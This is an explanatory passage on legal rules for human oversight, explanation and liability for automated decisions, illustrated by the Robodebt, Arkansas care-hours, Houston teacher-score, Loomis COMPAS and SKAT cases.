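Britain has relaxed the conditions for automated decisions but kept the right to human review. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can rely on its own legitimate interests to automate many decisions, which it can't do under the EU's Article 22. It must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result and obtain a human review. Mills & Reeve therefore doubt that Britain's more permissive law alone would have made Uber's process lawful there. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no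 human was meaningfully involved, so an officer's signature alone shouldn't exempt a refusal from these rules.

California's privacy regulations set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, examine it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. The conditions are close to what research on human reviewers would support, but a business could formally meet them and still give its reviewers too little time.

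When a neural network has scored a case, a reviewer can satisfy any of these rules by ignoring the score and deciding the case again from the file. This takes time, but a company can reduce the work by reviewing only the decisions that people contest. Review is quicker with a decision tree, because the reviewer can check each condition on the path and ask whether it makes sense for this person. An after-the-fact explanation of a network's score may also save time, but if it misrepresents how the network produced the score, the reviewer will check the wrong facts.

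### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides similar duties between the developers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The duties for such uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028.

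Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

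Neither article requires an interpretable model. A developer can explain a network's limits by reporting its error rates for different groups, and a caseworker can override a score that she can't trace to its inputs. For some purposes, error rates are more useful to her than a readable rule. But if "interpret its output correctly" includes knowing why this claimant scored 82, a large network alone can't meet the requirement. An added explanation would meet it only if tests showed that it was faithful and that caseworkers could use it to catch mistakes. The heat maps of X-rays did not clearly protect clinicians from biased predictions.

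Article 26 would matter more to a caseworker who has ten minutes for each file. Her office could buy the most readable model and still fail to give her adequate support. It could also give her training and formal authority, but question every override until she stopped making them. An inspector who looked only at training certificates would miss this, and would have a better chance of finding it by comparing how often staff overrode correct and incorrect scores.

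Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a bank still has this duty when a loan officer makes the final decision using the system's output. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

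Whatever model a bank uses, it can describe the system's role by saying that the officer saw a score, normally followed it and had the power not to. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. If the officer reached her own view from the file, her reasons may be enough. If she simply accepted a neural network's score, she has no reasons of her own to give, and the bank has to find out which facts led to the score. With a decision tree, the bank could have read those facts from the model. With a network, it might use explanation software, but it should test the software's explanation against the network before presenting it as the reason for the refusal.

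## Courts, inquiries and liability after a wrong decision

Rights to reasons and human review are supposed to catch wrong decisions early. Where they fail or don't exist, the person affected may have to sue or wait years for a public inquiry. Four cases from the 2010s, one in Australia and three in the United States, show what can happen. Some of the decision methods were simple and others complicated, but the people affected could rarely see how they worked.

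### Robodebt and averaged income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government billed people for benefits that it claimed to have overpaid. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the later inquiry, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme's program, which involved no machine learning, took a person's income for a tax year, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. It treated the difference as undeclared income.

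The spreading matters because Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight. Suppose a student receives $550 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, say she can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that. From July, when the tax year starts, until December, she studies, earns nothing and correctly reports this. In January she starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year's 26 fortnights she earns $26,000, which the program converts to $1,000 a fortnight:

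| July to December (13 fortnights) | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $550 | $550 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,525 |

The program bills her for $5,525, although she reported her income accurately and owes nothing. The bill would have been correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social-policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that people without standard full-time work are unlikely to have steady earnings, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

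Anyone who knew the benefit rules could have found this fault in income averaging with a calculator. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford says he warned about it in 2017, while thinking "they can't possibly have done that". A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions also rejected averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the government kept using averaging until 2019, and the program went on producing other debts.

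In July 2023, a Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Witnesses included the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes wrote in her preface, quoted in the Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

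### What happened to the officials and the victims

Some officials understood the problem from the start. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, knew of 2014 advice that averaging would require a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) records his evidence that he always knew the proposal involved averaging, and that he wrote the amendments that hid this. Ministers could easily have understood the rule, but the papers prepared for them misdescribed it.

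Holmes referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which first declined to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, the commission thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and pointed out that it couldn't punish anyone or compensate victims. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that a former High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals, and that the commission held private hearings with the six and 33 other witnesses.

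The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (March 2026) reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials from another department during the preparation of a Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. Neither will face prosecution on the commission's referral because, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*, a criminal court could not hear key admissions the two had made to the investigators, and the remaining evidence was too weak.

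The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) presents this as a rejection of the Royal Commission's finding that he had misled Cabinet. The Public Service Commission, which can impose sanctions, had found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

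Victims brought a class action, and a federal court approved a settlement in 2021. Morrison apologised in parliament for the distress but admitted no legal liability, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. For some victims, money is not the main issue. Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, told Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) she was disappointed that nobody would face criminal charges.

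### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit people with severe disabilities at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed how many hours of care each person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which set the hours from the results of a standard assessment. The state wanted an objective way to share out care, and the federal agency that approved the programme expected it to use one, according to the department's *Court ordered information*.

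Seven people sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in January 2017. In Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017), their lawyers accused the department of hiding a "secret computer algorithm" from the public. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) reports that the claimants said the change had cut their care by an average of 43%. Someone who learns only that she now gets fewer hours can't tell whether an assessor recorded an answer wrongly, the formula undervalues her condition, or the nurse had been generous. She would need different evidence to contest each.

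A judge temporarily stopped the department from cutting the seven claimants' hours, and the state's supreme court upheld his order in November 2017. In May 2018, the judge ruled that the department's public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

The judge ruled on procedure. He did not require the department to explain each person's hours, and he did not have to decide whether the formula gave people enough care. The department responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. The judge held it in contempt for "willful defiance", but the state's supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A state can therefore satisfy a duty to announce a formula without making it fairer, although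 a proper announcement gives people a chance to object before they lose care.

Individual letters that give reasons can also be inadequate. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) examines the notices that California sends to people who apply for food assistance. The researchers had a language model translate the state's eligibility rules into formal logic. A second program, a solver, then checked whether an agency's stated reason, together with the facts of the case, was consistent with those rules. If it wasn't, the solver identified the rule that the reason violated.

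They applied this check to 50 cases from a public register of appeals and found violations in explanations that looked reasonable or complete to a human reader. A violation shows that the stated reason doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be correct. The sample can't show how common bad notices are, because somebody had contested every case in it. The language model might also mistranslate a rule. But the check would suit a scheme like Robodebt. If the law required fortnightly income and a notice relied on a yearly average, the solver could flag the conflict without access to the program that issued the bill.

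### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

In Arkansas, the department at least had the formula. In Houston, not even the school district that dismissed teachers could see how their scores came about. The opinion in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes the system, which the district used from 2011 to 2015:

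1. A private company, SAS, compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the statewide average.
2. It divided the result by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the result is.
3. The number that came out determined which of five ratings the teacher received. The worst was for anyone below −2.

Two teachers whose pupils fell equally far behind could therefore get different ratings. If both had a result of −4, dividing it by a standard error of 2.1 would give one teacher a score of −1.9. Dividing it by a standard error of 1.9 would give the other −2.1 and the worst rating. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it classed as ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of them left in each of the first three years.

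SAS treated its software as a trade secret. The district never checked the scores or paid anyone else to check them, and admitted that teachers could not recalculate their own. The teachers' expert could not recalculate them either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would. The district would not promptly correct a known mistake, because each score depended on everyone else's. Correcting one meant paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change the scores of all the other teachers.

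The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested independently, and an appeal court held that this violated their right to due process. A general description of the laboratory's methods was not a substitute for independent testing. The judge thought the same reasoning protected the teachers, who had received general descriptions of the scoring method but nothing that would let them check a score.

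He wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", so he did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. But he ruled only that the district could not win this claim without a trial. The district settled in October 2017. It agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this effectively ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

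The teachers lost their other claims, including that judging teaching by these scores was irrational. The judge held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On his reasoning, a district might lawfully have dismissed the same people using an equally crude formula if it had published the formula and let teachers check the arithmetic. Disclosure would have protected them from miscalculated scores but not from a poor measure of teaching, although a public formula would have been easier to criticise at a school board meeting.

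### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

A year earlier, a defendant in Wisconsin had less success challenging a secret score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, rated him high on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the score because its developer, Northpointe, kept the method secret.

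In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that he could not properly challenge his risk score. The report on him listed 21 questions with his answers, including his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any errors. He could also have argued that other facts made the score misleading. The judge had seen the same report and had no further information about the score.

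This protects defendants from wrong inputs. Loomis could have objected if the report had counted an arrest twice, but nobody in the courtroom could have known if COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The same problem arose with gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of gender as an aid to accuracy without establishing who was right. It had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, and one justice objected to that refusal in a separate opinion.

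The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- Northpointe keeps the method secret.
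- The score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge can learn from these warnings to be careful, but not how much to discount a score of 8. Someone could calculate that from error rates for different groups of defendants in Wisconsin, even without the formula, but the state had not done the study.

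Both courts accepted that the scores were secret, but they ruled differently largely because the score mattered more in Houston than in Loomis. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the supreme court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Houston claimed that its score was only one factor, but its own target for removing teachers contradicted this. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives public bodies a motive to describe any secret score as one factor among many. Records of how often decisions follow the score would be better evidence than such a description.

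### What being able to read the method changed

| Case | Who could see the method | Who exposed the problem | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials who designed it | People who appealed, tribunal members, academics and the Royal Commission | Victims first, then taxpayers through settlements. Two officials received corruption findings. |
| Arkansas | The department | Seven claimants and their lawyers | People who lost care. The department had to change its procedure. |
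| Houston | SAS | The teachers, their union and their expert | Teachers who lost jobs. The district lost its policy and paid legal fees. |
| Loomis | Northpointe | Nobody could test this score's weights | Loomis served the sentence. The state had to add warnings. |

Robodebt had the simplest method and harmed by far the most people. Its simplicity helped those who challenged it, because a tribunal could see that a debt was false by comparing it with a few payslips, without an expert witness. It also made the officials' excuses much weaker, since nobody could blame averaging on a machine that had learned something unexpected. But the simplicity didn't lead anyone to stop the scheme, because those who could have either wanted the savings or received false accounts of how it worked.

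In Houston, the judge identified the secrecy itself as the fault, so the teachers did not have to show that any particular score was wrong, which they could not have done. Secrecy can therefore help someone who wants a court to stop a system, but it seriously hinders someone who wants compensation, who normally has to show what went wrong in her own case.

### What a claimant has to prove

The Houston teachers asked the court to stop a practice, and Loomis asked for a new sentence, but neither asked for damages. To win damages, a claimant usually has to prove that she suffered harm, that the defendant was at fault or its product was defective, and that the fault or defect caused the harm.

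Take a hospital that buys a model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Like the model in Caruana's example, it has learned to rate people with asthma as low risk. A doctor sees the low rating and sends an asthmatic patient home, where he dies. His family could sue the hospital for negligence, in which case they must show that it failed to take reasonable care, or sue the developer for selling a defective product. Either way, causation has three links:

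1. The asthma rule lowered his rating.
2. The low rating led the doctor to send him home.
3. He would have survived in hospital.

If the model is a short list of rules, an expert can prove the first link in minutes, and the rule is also strong evidence of a defect. If it is a neural network, an expert has to run it again with asthma removed from the patient's record. This requires the version the hospital used that day, which the hospital might be unable to supply if it has since replaced the model. If the family doesn't suspect asthma, they may also have to pay for tests of many inputs before they find the one that mattered.

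A readable model is much less help in proving the second link, that the model affected the doctor's decision, and the third, that the decision caused the death. The doctor may say, as Loomis's judge did, that she would have made the same decision without the model. The third link is a medical question. If 5 in every 100 such patients die at home and 3 of those 5 would have died in hospital too, the chance that the decision caused this death is 40%. A court that asks whether the decision more likely than not caused the death would find against the family, even if everyone could clearly see the asthma rule.

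### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes parts of a liability claim easier to prove. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an AI system is the developer. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

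Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. A developer that handed over a file of network weights might therefore also have to provide its test results for patients with asthma.

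Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but tells courts to presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. It must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. According to the directive's preamble, someone suing over an AI system need not explain the features that make her case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

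The presumptions would help the patient's family most with the first link. The family could argue that a defect is likely by showing that the hospital sent home several asthmatic patients who became seriously ill, without having to find the asthma pattern inside the network. The developer could answer with tests showing that asthma didn't affect this patient's rating. This would give it a reason to run and keep such tests, which it otherwise has an incentive to avoid when its model is unreadable.

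A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it sold the product, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The fact that nobody can read a neural network shouldn't be enough to establish the defence, because running the model on pairs of patients who differed only in asthma would have revealed the defect.

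### Losses that the directive doesn't cover

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Someone who suffers a covered injury can also claim the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages.

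Most of the decisions that models make about loans, jobs and benefits therefore fall outside the directive. The woman refused a mortgage because of her postcode lost money and perhaps suffered discrimination, but she wasn't injured. A European teacher dismissed because of a secret score would be in the same position, as would most victims of a European Robodebt. Someone who developed an infection because a formula cut her care hours too far might have a claim if the agency had bought the formula as commercial software and her family could show a defect. If the agency had written the formula for its own use, the directive probably wouldn't apply, since it covers only products supplied or first used commercially.

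In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have filled part of this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims for damages for any type of harm that national law recognised, including financial loss. Courts could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if it refused. If the claimant proved a relevant fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, courts could have presumed that it did.

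Under the proposal, a refused borrower would still have had to prove that the bank or its developer had broken a duty meant to protect her, and that the model's output had caused her loss. But she wouldn't have had to trace how a badly chosen input had affected a neural network's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

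She can still use other laws. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of its rules. In discrimination cases, EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once the claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, such as the falling approval rate and the ten matched applicants in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story. Her right to an explanation may also help her gather evidence. For ordinary negligence, though, she depends on national rules, which differ between member states and mostly predate AI.

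### When the organisation has to explain its own system

An organisation can also lose a case because it cannot prove enough about its own system. Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds, worth about £1.4 billion. Traders had bought and sold shares around dividend dates so that more than one party could reclaim tax that had been paid only once. SKAT sued in England for fraudulent misrepresentation and lost. The law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) describes the judgment in *SKAT v Solo Capital*.

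To win, SKAT had to show that somebody fraudulently made a false statement and that SKAT relied on it when it paid. The employee who processed the claims didn't have to assess whether their statements were true, so the court found that no person had relied on them. Under English law, a computer system can also rely on a statement if its designers built it on the basis that anyone entering information vouched for its truth. SKAT produced no evidence that its system had been built on that basis, and the system paid whenever someone submitted a properly completed form.

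The court called SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that these controls, not the alleged lies, had caused the payments. On this view, the traders had exploited the system but had not deceived SKAT.

SKAT's system was very easy to follow, so opacity did not defeat the claim. Its simplicity may have hurt SKAT, because everyone could see that it checked almost nothing. The law firm Dechert nevertheless thinks the judgment should worry organisations that use black boxes, since they may be unable to show what their systems depend on. This is a prediction about a point the court did not have to decide, but the difficulty is real. Suppose a borrower overstates her income and a bank sues her for fraud. With a decision tree, the bank can point to the question about income on her path and show that her true income would have led to a refusal. With a neural network, it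 would need to have kept the version that approved her and run it again with the correct figure. In both cases, a design document written before the dispute would help if it recorded that the model assumes applicants' figures are true.

SKAT obtained permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in March 2027.
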